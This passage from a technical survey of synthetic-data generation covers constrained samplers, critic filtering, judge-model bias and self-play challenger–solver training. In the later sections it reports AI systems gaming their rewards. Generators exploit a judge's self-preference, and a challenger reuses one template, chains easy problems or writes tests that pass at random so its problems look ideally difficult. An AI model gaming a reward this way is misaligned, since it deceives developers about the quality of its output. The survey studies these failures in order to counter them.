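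Separate quotas can also hide gaps. Suppose a developer wants half poems and half stories, with half of all texts for children and half for adults. A set with only poems for children and stories for adults meets both quotas but lacks two of the four combinations. To detect such gaps, Sharma and colleagues compute the entropy over all feasible combinations and divide it by its maximum. This set scores log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. Their own question sets scored between 0.77 and 0.91, and existing ones between 0.35 and 0.70.

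Finally, a condition in the prompt has no effect if the generator ignores it. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a test in which models with assigned personas correctly showed or withheld a behaviour in 91.5% of 400 trials. Failures seem likely to be more common for unusual conditions, because models strongly favour familiar content. If so, the rare cases that the plan was meant to add are the most likely to be missing.

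### Building the rules into the sampler

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSynth*, make invalid combinations impossible instead of filtering them out. They separate the choice of a plan z from the writing of the text x:

P(x, z) = P(z) · P(x | z)

A probabilistic circuit chooses the plan, and a language model writes the text. The circuit is a network of sums and products that can compute the exact probability of any plan or part of a plan. Cheng and colleagues build it from logical rules, for example that a male patient can't be diagnosed as pregnant, so any plan that breaks a rule has a probability of exactly zero.

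To learn which valid plans are common, they had a large Llama model write 100,000 plans with matching texts, discarded those that broke a rule, and fitted the circuit to the rest. A developer can then set minimum shares for rare cases. The program looks for the distribution that meets these minimums and is otherwise as close as possible to the original in KL divergence.

Suppose the circuit has learned to choose children's adventures 45% of the time, adult adventures 45%, adult horror 10%, and never children's horror. If the developer asks for at least 20% horror, the closest distribution to the learned one is 40%, 40% and 20%. The two kinds of adventure become less common but stay in the same proportion to each other.

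Cheng and colleagues compared their method with TreeSynth, which divides the possible data into a tree of categories that don't overlap:

| Type of data | Valid outputs, TreeSynth | Valid outputs, CircuitSynth | Rare combinations covered, TreeSynth | Rare combinations covered, CircuitSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in 16 categories (WebNLG) | 96.8% | 100% | 35.2% | 52.1% |
| Facts from Wikipedia tables (DART) | 92.4% | 100% | 25.1% | 46.8% |
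| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 81.2% | 100% | 18.5% | 42.5% |

The rules alone don't produce variety. A circuit not trained on the Llama model's plans always produced valid plans but covered only 10.5% of the rare combinations in WebNLG. Even the full method missed about half of them.

The guarantee covers only the rules somebody wrote down, so a plan can satisfy all of them and still be absurd. The circuit may also become too large to build if many rules depend on one another. The method therefore suits medical records or product data with clear fields better than open-ended stories.

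### Learning conversation plans from real conversations

In a conversation, the order of events matters as well as which events occur. A tutor might ask a question, find that the student is confused, give a hint and then explain the answer. Nobody can list every plausible sequence, so *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes using a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to learn them from real conversations.

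A GFlowNet builds a plan one move at a time, and training aims to make each complete plan's probability proportional to its reward:

P(plan) = R(plan) / Z

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible plans. For each plan, training reduces the square of this difference:

log Z + log P(plan) − log R(plan)

If the only two plans have rewards of 3 and 1, the ideal GFlowNet chooses the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. A model that only maximises its average reward would always choose the first. In the experiments, plans received a high reward if their length, mix of moves and transitions resembled those of real conversations. A language model then wrote a line of dialogue for each move.

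The researchers compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward, and with a language model that wrote whole conversations from examples. These are the results for mathematics tutoring, with GPT-5.6 Terra writing the text:

| Source of the conversations | Fidelity | Coverage | Student's score on real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
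| Plans from reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Plans from the GFlowNet | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Real conversations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Fidelity measures how many generated conversations fall within the usual range of real ones, and coverage measures how much of the real variety they span. The student model was a classifier that predicted whether the tutor had resolved the learner's confusion, and the score is its F1, which combines precision and recall. Reinforcement learning produced realistic conversations of mostly one kind, and the classifier trained on them did worse than always guessing the more common answer (0.37). Because the GFlowNet used the same reward, its advantage over reinforcement learning comes from sampling in proportion to that reward instead of maximising it.

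The GFlowNet did not help with every prediction. For predicting whether a conversation would drift off topic, no synthetic dataset worked meaningfully better than always guessing the more common answer.

This approach depends less on what a designer can anticipate, because the sequences come from data. But it needs that data (here, 2,500 real tutoring conversations labelled with 24 kinds of move), and it can't supply strategies those tutors never used. The fidelity and coverage scores also rely partly on the planned moves, and the researchers didn't check whether the written dialogue followed them. If the language model turned a planned hint into a full explanation, it would still count as a hint in the scores.

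## What critics accept, reject and request

A plan for a dataset only helps if the generator follows it, so most pipelines have a critic check the results. A critic can do four different jobs, and they affect variety in different ways:

| Job | What the critic has to see | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a bad example | The example and its requirements | Can remove kinds of example but not add any |
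| Correct a bad example | The same, plus what went wrong | Can save a kind that rejection would lose |
| Compare an example with the set | The example and the data collected so far | Limits repetition |
| Request what is missing | The whole set and a list of what it should contain | Can add kinds that the set lacks |

Rejection can't add variety, because it only chooses from what the generator has already written. A request changes what the generator writes next.

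### How a filter removes rare examples

Suppose 20% of the candidates are rare kinds of example, and the critic accepts 95% of common examples but only 60% of rare ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 760 of the 800 common examples and 120 of the 200 rare ones. Rare examples fall from 20% of the candidates to 13.6% of the accepted examples (120 of 880).

If the accepted set becomes the source for the next round, and the generator reproduces its proportions, the loss of rare examples compounds. Each round multiplies the ratio of rare to common examples by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Rare examples make up 9.1% of the accepted set after two rounds and 5.9% after three. This loss is not visible in the acceptance rate, because the critic accepts 88% of the candidates in the first round and more in each later one.

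The critic may be right to reject rare examples more often if they contain more mistakes, but their share of the accepted data falls either way. To end up with 20% rare examples at these pass rates, the developer would need about 28% of the candidates to be rare.

A filter can also have the opposite effect. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, generated questions about German law at four levels of difficulty, the hardest of which required two or more sections of a statute. Their reviewer model, which they call "strictly subtractive", cut 31,777 candidates to 23,905 but kept all 441 of the hardest questions, so their share rose from 1.4% to 1.8%. Most of the rejected questions were easy ones, where paraphrases were common, and the reviewer was told to look for repeats within each passage. Some of the 441 hard questions may still be incorrect,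 even though the reviewer passed them all.

### Correct programs that fail generated tests

For code, the critic is often a program that runs each solution on a set of tests and keeps the solutions that pass. If a model wrote the tests, any gaps and mistakes in them affect which solutions pass. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, studied this using problems, solutions and tests written by DeepSeek-V3. In each experiment they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 70,000 accepted solutions and a fixed amount of other data, then measured how many benchmark problems it solved on the first attempt.

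Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the student's score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it. Stricter filtering also removed a larger share of the hard problems than of the easy ones. Losing hard problems probably matters, because a training set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems led to a score 6 points higher than one with 20% hard and 40% easy, when solutions in both sets had to pass only 60% of their tests.

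Programmers then reviewed 300 of the Python solutions. Of those that had failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. Only 21% of the generated tests were both correct and complete, and another 54% were correct but left out some cases. So the filter rejected many solutions that were probably correct and could also accept wrong ones. But these were the simplest tests in the study, and better ones may reject fewer correct solutions.

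One remedy is to accept solutions that pass most of the tests. Thresholds of 60% to 80% generally produced better student models than a threshold of 100%, but the benefit depended on the tests. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% reduced scores by half a point with the simplest tests but raised them by about a point with tests that the model wrote after seeing a candidate solution and being told to target edge cases. The gain may not come from variety alone, since a looser threshold probably also lets in more hard problems.

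Gureja and colleagues also replaced the tests with a judge model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4.1 mini, which picked one solution per problem as correct. Students trained on these solutions did about as well as those trained on solutions that passed the better tests. Yet each judge's selections overlapped with those of the tests by only about a third. A student can therefore perform well even when the filter discards much useful data.

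### Reviews by several small models

A pipeline can also combine the verdicts of several critics. Gao, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *A Strategic Coordination Framework of Small LLMs Matches Large LLMs*, did this with five models of seven to eight billion parameters in a system called GRA, for generator, reviewer and adjudicator. For each example, a program randomly picks one model to write it and several others to review it. The reviewers score the response from 0 to 10 on six qualities, such as correctness and clarity, and the program applies three rules:

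- If the average score is below 8, it rejects the example.
- If the average is at least 8 and the reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of at most 1.5, it accepts the example.
- If the average is at least 8 but the reviewers disagree more than that, another model, the adjudicator, reads their comments and decides.

One task was to add the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by both 3 and 5. The generated answer was 90, but the correct sum is 15 + 30 + 45 + 60 + 75 + 90 = 315. Two reviewers gave the answer average scores of 9.8 and 9.7, and the third gave it 4.5. The overall average of 8 was high enough to pass, but the answer went to the adjudicator because the reviewers disagreed, and the adjudicator rejected it.

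These rules are better at keeping out bad examples than at keeping good but unusual ones. If two reviewers give an answer 10 and the third gives it 3, the average is 7.7 and the program discards it without consulting the adjudicator. Any single reviewer can also veto an instruction. If three reviewers judge independently and each passes 95% of common instructions and 60% of rare ones, the veto would cut the share of rare instructions from 20% to 5.9% in one round, the same drop that a single critic causes in three rounds. Real reviewers tend to agree more often than independent ones would, so the loss would be smaller.

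GRA produced 51,000 examples from each of three seed datasets. With Alpaca seeds, a Qwen student trained on GRA's data averaged 60.4 on ten benchmarks, while one trained on data from a single 72-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.0. A Llama student scored about the same with either set of training data (52.1 and 52.7).

The reviews seem to have contributed little. The Llama student averaged 51.2 with no review, 51.0 with one reviewer, 51.3 with several reviewers and a majority vote, and 52.1 with the full system. How the models were mixed made a much larger difference. The Qwen student scored 59.5 when the program assigned roles at random, 52.1 when one Llama model did everything, and 48.6 when each model had a fixed role. Random assignment also varies which model writes the examples, so more varied writing may explain the gain better than more careful reviewing.

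### Correcting an example instead of discarding it

Usually, a model corrects generated responses by commenting on each one and then rewriting it. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared this with a cheaper method. They collected comments on what was good and what could be better in 1,000 carefully chosen reference examples, then had GPT-4o mini apply those comments to new responses on related subjects.

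| Correction of the responses | Student's win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Student's win rate, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 29.8% |
| Comments on each response | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| Comments from the reference examples | 44.0% | 35.9% |

The two kinds of correction score too closely on AlpacaEval 2 to tell apart, since the standard error is about 1.7 points. The method that applies the same comments to as many as 20 new responses is clearly ahead on Arena-Hard, but this reuse might make the responses more alike.

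Correction matters most for rare cases, because the generator fails on them more often. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CasualSynth* with a system called CausalSynth. A program draws a set of facts about an imaginary patient from a model of causes and effects, and a language model writes a clinical note that must contain them. A checker then extracts the facts from the note and compares them with the original set.

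If the pipeline simply discarded every failed note, unusual patients would gradually disappear from the data. CausalSynth keeps the planned facts, discards only the note, and tells the model which fact it got wrong, for example that it wrote "no fever" for a patient with a temperature of 39°C. The model then tries again. In a test with 37 variables from intensive care, the share of plans that the model had written correctly rose with the number of attempts:

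| Model and type of case | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, typical | 82% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, atypical | 18% | 55% | 72% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, typical | 55% | 72% | 81% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B, atypical | 5% | 18% | 35% | 58% |

If 20% of the plans were atypical, notes written from them would make up 5% of the larger model's accepted notes after one attempt and 18% after ten. The system also logs every plan that still fails, so the developer can see which cases are missing. Cheng and colleagues also tried having the small model write first, using the large model only for atypical plans that the small one had failed three times. They then needed the large model about an eleventh as much, and fewer than 5% of the plans failed.

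### Scoring examples as a group

How useful an example is depends partly on the others in the set. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, measured such effects directly. They defined the value of a group of examples G by how much it improves the model's predictions on a reference set (written here so that higher is better):

value(G) = loss after training without G − loss after training with G

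Loss measures how badly the model predicts the reference text. The usual shortcut is to calculate it for each example separately and average the results.

Jiao and Xiong built groups with almost identical averages but different mixtures, drawn from between 1 and 20 clusters of similar texts. The groups' true values still differed widely. They then chose groups at random, by the average of the individual values, or by group value, and trained a model on each selection. The table gives the average benchmark accuracy:

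| Training and group size | Random | Individual values | Group value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 5,120 examples | 30.9% | 31.2% | 32.0% |
| Pretraining, 10,240 examples | 30.8% | 30.5% | 31.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 128 examples | 34.2% | 33.5% | 35.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, 512 examples | 34.0% | 34.2% | 35.2% |

Group value did best every time, though by a point or less. Jiao and Xiong emphasise a larger gain on pretraining tests where the model writes its own answer. With groups of 5,120, group value improved these scores by 16.9% over the starting model, compared with 6.3% for individual values. But most of that advantage came from one reading test, SQuAD, and group value had no advantage on SQuAD with groups of 10,240, where the overall gains were 9.1% and 4.7%. The experiments are good evidence that individual scores miss something, but the size of the benefit is uncertain,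 especially for models larger than those tested, which had 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

Interactions between examples probably matter more when the data is repetitive. In a pool with 50 rewrites of each web document, tripling the weight that one selection method gave to relations between examples improved its results by 4.7%.

Measuring group value requires a training run for each group, so Jiao and Xiong also looked for a low-compute way to choose which groups to measure. The best indicator was gradient diversity, which is how much the parameter changes that individual examples would produce differ from one another. By measuring only the 20% of groups with the highest gradient diversity, they found 75% of the most valuable tenth of groups, compared with 44% when they chose groups by Vendi score and 20% when they chose at random. High gradient diversity indicates that a group's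 individual scores are more likely to be misleading, not that the group is good.

### Requesting what is missing

A critic with access to the whole set can also influence what the generator writes next. *DataEvolver* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for images that contain legible text, such as signs and posters. In each round, the system searches for images, and fixed checks reject those that are blurred, duplicated, illegible or off topic. A language model critic uses the counts of each kind of failure to suggest better searches and prompts. After a round with many duplicates, it suggested more varied searches, and duplicates fell from 278 to 148.

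The system also counts the accepted images for every pair of topic and subtopic. If a pair has too few, an image generator makes more, and they go through the same checks. Yan and colleagues removed the critic and the generator in turn, with 100,000 training images in each version:

| Version | Candidates accepted | Topics covered | Student's text score, scenes | Student's text score, long texts |
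|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67% | 96% | 1.78 | 2.16 |
| Without the critic | 53% | 94% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Without the generator | 61% | 82% | 1.40 | 1.37 |

Requests for missing topics accounted for most of the gain in coverage, while the critic's suggestions improved quality more. With 750,000 images, the student's score for scenes rose to 8.45 out of 100, compared with 4.56 for the best existing dataset. Even the best version therefore wrote very little text correctly. The system could also only fill gaps in a list of topics fixed in advance.

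The evidence that such requests help is weaker for text. Apartsin and Aperstein, in *SynSmith*, used seven critics that send specific complaints, such as an overused phrase, to a model that rewrites the generator's prompt. One, the coverage critic, looks for real examples unlike anything in the generated set and adds them to the prompt. It made no measurable difference to classifiers trained on the data, while a critic that judges whole batches and another that keeps a list of banned phrases helped. The coverage critic may have added little because the system was already requesting the least common combinations of attributes.

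### Favouring familiar text

A critic's preferences can also narrow the data. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families make 9,312 comparisons between pairs of responses. Each family's responses came from a smaller model than its judge, so no judge saw its own output. Because some families write better responses, they compared how often each judge favoured its own family's responses with how often the other judges favoured those same responses. By this measure, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

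Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. They assigned such text about twice the probability per token, and when Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable each response was to the judge, the preference shrank by 61%. This is only a correlation, but it is another reason to expect critics to reject good examples that are unusual. A generator trained against such a critic can also learn to exploit the preference.

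In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in all the judges it tested on text about images, though GPT-4o's was fairly weak.

Not all judges favor their own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters was 2.8% harsher on Qwen models than other judges were. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong bias among leading models toward their own families.

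The bias can also distort the final evaluation. According to *Preference Leakage* (2025), judges favour students trained on data from a model related to the judge, such as one from the same family. If a developer uses the same model as generator and final judge, the student's score may therefore rise without the student improving.

### Rating long sets

There is little evidence that a judge model can assess the diversity of a large dataset as a whole. Most tests use very small sets. In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), GPT-4 compared sets of five sentences. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that a judge and human raters mostly agreed, but on just 18 prompts with four responses from each model. Larger sets are probably harder to judge, because the number of pairs to compare grows from 45 for ten examples to nearly 500,000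 for 1,000 examples.

Counting a judge's labels, as Solati Dehkordi and Lampos did with stories, is safer. They checked their judge against people on 100 samples and found 89.9% agreement, close to the 91.6% agreement between the people. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), GPT-5.2 sorts correct solutions to each mathematics problem by approach, so two solutions that differ only in wording count as one.

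### Other model families, executable checks and human audits

A critic can also share the generator's errors. If 10% of the generated answers are wrong, a critic that catches four out of five errors leaves about 2% wrong, but a critic that makes the same mistakes as the generator may catch none. Using a critic from another model family should reduce this risk, and it avoids a critic's preference for output from its own family. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, changing which model families were on the judging panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

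But mixing model families doesn't guarantee better verdicts. The panel agreed with human raters on only 57% of the pairs where the raters agreed with each other. When Gureja and colleagues used tests from three models instead of one, the student's score rose 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java but fell 1 point in Python. Other biases remain. In 55% of the pairs that Awuni and colleagues tested, the judge changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the two responses. A developer can run both orders and average the results, but then each reversed verdict becomes a tie and gives no information.

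Executable checks have better support, despite the faults in generated tests. Gureja and colleagues took about 41,000 problems for which they had one solution that passed and another that failed. On average, the passing solutions passed 85% of their tests and the failing ones 5%. The student trained on the passing solutions scored 3 points higher than the one trained on the failing solutions. Both used the same problems, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. Such checks only work where a program can recognise a good answer, so they help little with stories. A program can also record how often a solver model answers a problem correctly, but that mainly measures difficulty.

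Human audits help developers set the critic's strictness. Cheng and colleagues compared their checker with human verdicts on 500 samples. At the strictest setting, only 0.8% of the notes it accepted contained an error, compared with 1.8% at the setting they chose. But the strictest setting accepted only 78% of the valid notes, compared with 96%. The model then had to rewrite many good notes, and the accuracy of the final data fell from 99.1% to 94.3%.

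People audit more reliably when the answer can be checked. The junior and senior programmers' tests had a kappa of 0.77 on which solutions were correct (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while two language researchers comparing open-ended responses for Awuni and colleagues reached only 0.48. An audit should also include rejected examples, because critics such as Simula's reject many correct answers. If the developer samples common and rare examples separately, they can measure how much more often the critic wrongly rejects the rare ones, then decide whether to change the critic or just request more rare candidates.

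## Generating problems at the learner's level of difficulty

A correct and unusual problem is still useless for training if the student always or never solves it. To find problems of intermediate difficulty, some pipelines use the student as the critic. One model, the challenger, writes a problem, and the student, called the solver, attempts it several times. The share of successful attempts determines the challenger's reward, which is highest for problems the solver gets right only some of the time. Both then train, and the cycle repeats. The challenger and solver are often a single model with different prompts.

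A fixed set of problems quickly runs out of useful ones. *D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a Qwen model solved the problems in two mathematics datasets before and after one pass of training. The share of medium-difficulty problems fell sharply. Many had become easy, while the model still could not solve most of the hardest ones.

### Why a problem needs both right and wrong answers

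Most of these systems train the solver with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm from the first section that compares several answers to the same problem. Each answer i has a reward rᵢ and receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a fraction p of the answers are right. The rewards then have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). With five right answers out of ten, these are 1 and −1. With two out of ten, they are 2 and −0.5, so each right answer has more weight when right answers are rare.

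If all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the solver learns nothing from the problem.

The variance p(1 − p) is a common measure of how much a problem can teach. It is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.16 at 20%, 0.09 at 10%, and 0 at either end. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Bae and colleagues (2025) for this use:

KL(π_init‖π\*) ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

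Here π_init is the model before training, π\* is the best model under the KL-regularised objective, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from π_init. The further apart the two models are, the more there is to learn. But the formula only gives a minimum distance, so it doesn't prove that a model learns less from a problem it solves 20% of the time than from one it solves 50% of the time.

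In practice, very hard problems also waste attempts when every attempt fails. A solver that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all of its first eight attempts about two times in three.

### Four rewards for the challenger

The best-known systems differ in how they reward the challenger and where they get correct answers. Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025) has a model write coding tasks and checks the answers by running code. R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025) has no answer key and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. SPICE (Liu, Jin et al., 2025) takes the correct answer from a document that only the challenger can see. D2Evo starts from real problems but, like R-Zero, labels the new ones with the most common answer.

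In this table, p is the share of answers that match the answer key, and s is the share that match the most common answer:

| System | Challenger's reward |
|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p |
| R-Zero | min(s, 1 − s) |
| SPICE | exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02) |
| D2Evo | 1 if s lies in a target band from l to u; (s/l)^a below it; ((1 − s)/(1 − u))^a above it |

The exponent a controls how fast D2Evo's reward falls outside the band.

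Suppose the solver attempts the fog bank problem from the first section ten times. Three answers are 2,048 minutes, which is correct. Six are 2,304, the result of multiplying 256 by 9, and one is 18,432, the result of multiplying 256 by 72. So p is 0.3, but s is 0.6, because the most common answer is wrong. The next table compares this problem with an easy and a hard one, with a target band of 0.4 to 0.8 and a = 1 for D2Evo:

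| Reward | Fog bank (3 right, 6 with the same wrong answer) | Easy problem (9 right) | Hard problem (1 right, no answer given more than twice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| R-Zero | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| SPICE | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| D2Evo | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

R-Zero's values look low because its reward can't exceed 0.5. Only Absolute Zero's formula gives the hard problem the highest reward. Under R-Zero and D2Evo, the fog bank problem scores well even though the answer chosen by vote is wrong.

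### What success rate to aim for

Liu and colleagues tried several rewards in their system, using the same four-billion-parameter Qwen model each time. One reward was 1 if the solver got some attempts right and some wrong, and 0 otherwise.

| Challenger's reward | Mathematics | General reasoning | Reported overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero's | 48.2 | 30.8 | 40.7 |
| 1 for mixed results, otherwise 0 | 48.6 | 31.6 | 41.4 |
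| R-Zero's | 50.0 | 33.9 | 43.6 |
| SPICE's | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

If the other two columns are weighted by their number of tests (seven in mathematics and four general), the overall averages for the first three rewards are between half a point and just over a point higher than reported. SPICE's reward may therefore lead R-Zero's by closer to 0.8 points than 1.3. It leads Absolute Zero's by about three points or more.

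Absolute Zero's formula seems to push the challenger towards the hardest problem that is still solvable. In practice it can't go that far, because a handful of attempts can't distinguish a success rate of 2% from one of zero. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analyse a version of this reward for a challenger that puts bugs into real software. The solver makes eight attempts to fix each bug. If it always or never succeeds, the challenger gets −0.8. Otherwise it gets 1 − 1.8 times the observed success rate. For a bug with a true success rate of p, the average reward works out as:

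R(p) = 1 − 1.8 · [p + (1 − p)⁸]

The last term is the chance that all eight attempts fail. Wei and colleagues put the optimum at around 20%. Setting the slope to zero gives 26%, but the curve is fairly flat between the two, with an average reward of 0.34 at 20% and 0.37 at 26%. The average reward is much lower at 10% (0.05) and at 50% (0.09).

The plain reward 1 − p has the same optimum if the challenger earns nothing for problems that the solver never solves. More attempts would move the optimum towards harder problems, to a solve rate of about 11% with 32 attempts. The target difficulty therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as the reward formula.

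The exact target may not matter much. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at a 50% success rate, and the model's final accuracy fell by 2%. Wei and colleagues dropped the success rate and rewarded the challenger only for valid bugs, and the solver did almost as well. They suspect that the challenger can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. Their challenger was still changing during training, though, because it shared its parameters with the solver.

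### How a challenger gets by with one template

None of these formulas depends on what a problem is about, so a challenger can find one kind of problem with adjustable difficulty and keep using it. Wei and colleagues call this the "tunnel-vision challenger" and give the example of long multiplication, where the challenger only has to add more digits as the solver improves.

The challenger can also get nearly the maximum SPICE reward by chaining familiar problems together, without writing a new kind of problem. Suppose the solver gets a certain kind of equation right 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will solve a problem that needs three such equations in a row about 51% of the time. When the solver reaches 90% on single equations, the challenger can chain six of them, for a success rate of about 53%.

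A challenger that writes its own tests could, in theory, write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time, whatever the solver does. The problem would appear to have the ideal difficulty, but the solver would learn nothing from it.

To discourage repetition, R-Zero groups the problems in each training batch by how much their wording overlaps, measured by BLEU, and penalizes each problem by its group's share of the batch. With a penalty weight of 1, if 32 of 128 problems follow one template closely enough to form a group, each loses 0.25, which is half of the maximum difficulty reward.

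### Repetition across rounds and behind new wording

*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while repetition increased. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the challenger can reuse a template from an earlier round without being penalized. It also compares only wording, so a problem that reuses a template in new words counts as new.

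A farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs in total, and the question is how many rabbits there are. A car park has motorcycles and cars, 35 vehicles with 94 wheels, and the question is how many cars there are. The wording has little in common, but both problems need the same pair of equations:

x + y = 35
2x + 4y = 94

Both answers are 12. A solver that can do the first problem learns very little about mathematics from the second.

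To detect such pairs, R-Diverse compares solutions instead of questions. A coding model turns each problem into a short Python function in which the numbers become inputs called n1 and n2, the unknowns become x and y, and words such as "rabbit" may not appear. The two problems above should give almost identical functions. Another model turns each function into an embedding, and the cosine similarity between two embeddings measures how similar the skills required by the two problems are. The function doesn't have to be fully correct, since it is only used for comparison. R-Diverse uses this similarity in place of BLEU in the batch penalty.

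R-Diverse also keeps a memory of problems from earlier rounds and penalises new ones that resemble them:

penalty = 0.5 · max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

The first part discourages copies of any single earlier problem. The second discourages problems from areas the challenger has already covered heavily, even if they don't closely match any one problem. For a new problem with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.35, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. With this penalty, a problem of ideal difficulty earns no more than a completely new one whose most common answer gets 75% of the votes.

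The problems keep changing, so the solver might forget earlier skills. To reduce this risk, about 30% of its training data in each round comes from the memory.

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models this way and compared their average scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero, 3 rounds | R-Zero, 5 rounds | R-Diverse, 3 rounds | R-Diverse, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
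| 4 billion parameters | 42.58 | 49.07 | 42.9 | 50.68 | 52.59 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.18 | 54.69 | 53.1 | 55.40 | 56.46 |

With R-Zero, the smaller model lost almost everything it had gained. R-Diverse kept improving both models in every round.

GPT-4o also judged whether new problems duplicated any of their three nearest neighbours from earlier rounds. For R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training, while for R-Diverse it fell from 59% to 53%. These trends are more informative than the levels, which are high partly because GPT-4o was told to count two problems as duplicates if they needed the same core technique, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt.

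The problems stayed difficult despite their variety. In each round, the solver that the challenger had trained against solved 47% to 51% of the new problems. The problems also became harder over the rounds. The solver from the first round solved 55% of the first round's problems but only 41% of the fifth's.

Removing parts of the system from the smaller model's training shows what each contributes:

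| Version of R-Diverse | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.59 |
| Without replaying old problems | 51.18 |
| Without comparing solution programs | 50.50 |
| Without the memory penalty | 49.88 |
| Without the memory penalty or replay | 49.62 |

If these versions also ran for five rounds, either the memory or the program comparison was enough to prevent most of R-Zero's decline. The memory was still empty in the first round, so it can't explain that round's gain, which was 6.4 of the 10 points gained overall.

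The size of the advantage over R-Zero is less certain than it appears in the table. More than half of the 3.5-point gap on the smaller model comes from two sets of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Scores on one of these sets fluctuated between 2% and 16% from round to round.

Comparing programs also works only for problems that a short program can solve, and it has no obvious equivalent for stories or advice.

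### A reward for new concepts

*OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of whether variety matters. A single model writes and solves the problems, starting from one problem, "What is 1+1?" The reward for writing a problem has separate parts for difficulty, solution length and diversity. The diversity part is the cosine distance between the new problem and the most similar earlier one. OpenSIR therefore has a memory too, but it compares the text of the problems, not their solutions.

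Kwan and colleagues trained a small Llama model with and without the diversity part:

| | Concepts covered | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 25.58 | 14.31 |
| Without the diversity reward | 3,328 | 26.84 | 14.52 |
| With the diversity reward | 5,914 | 29.57 | 17.02 |

About two-thirds of the improvement in mathematics depended on the diversity reward, and so did almost all of the improvement in general reasoning. The number of concepts is a less reliable measure, because the model names the concepts in its own problems and may use several names for the same one. But people who labelled samples of 50 problems also found that OpenSIR's topics broadened during training, whereas R-Zero's were concentrated in a few.

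Variety may matter most for models that have already had a lot of training. When Kwan and colleagues applied R-Zero to four tuned models, the changes in their average mathematics scores ranged from −2.7 to +1.6 points. OpenSIR raised all four averages, by 2.4 to 4.0 points.

The challenger also has to keep learning. When Kwan and colleagues trained only the solver, the small Llama model averaged 25.89 on mathematics, hardly better than before training. The difficulty of the problems also varied far more during training than when they trained both the challenger and the solver.

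### Wrong answers and impossible problems

In the fog bank example, six of ten attempts gave 2,304, so a majority vote would mark that answer as correct. Training would then reward the solver for multiplying by 9, and an even larger share of its attempts would probably make the same mistake in the next vote.

Choosing problems of medium difficulty makes wrong labels more likely. R-Zero's reward is highest when half of the answers agree, and a majority vote is not very reliable at that level of agreement. Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79% to 63% during training.

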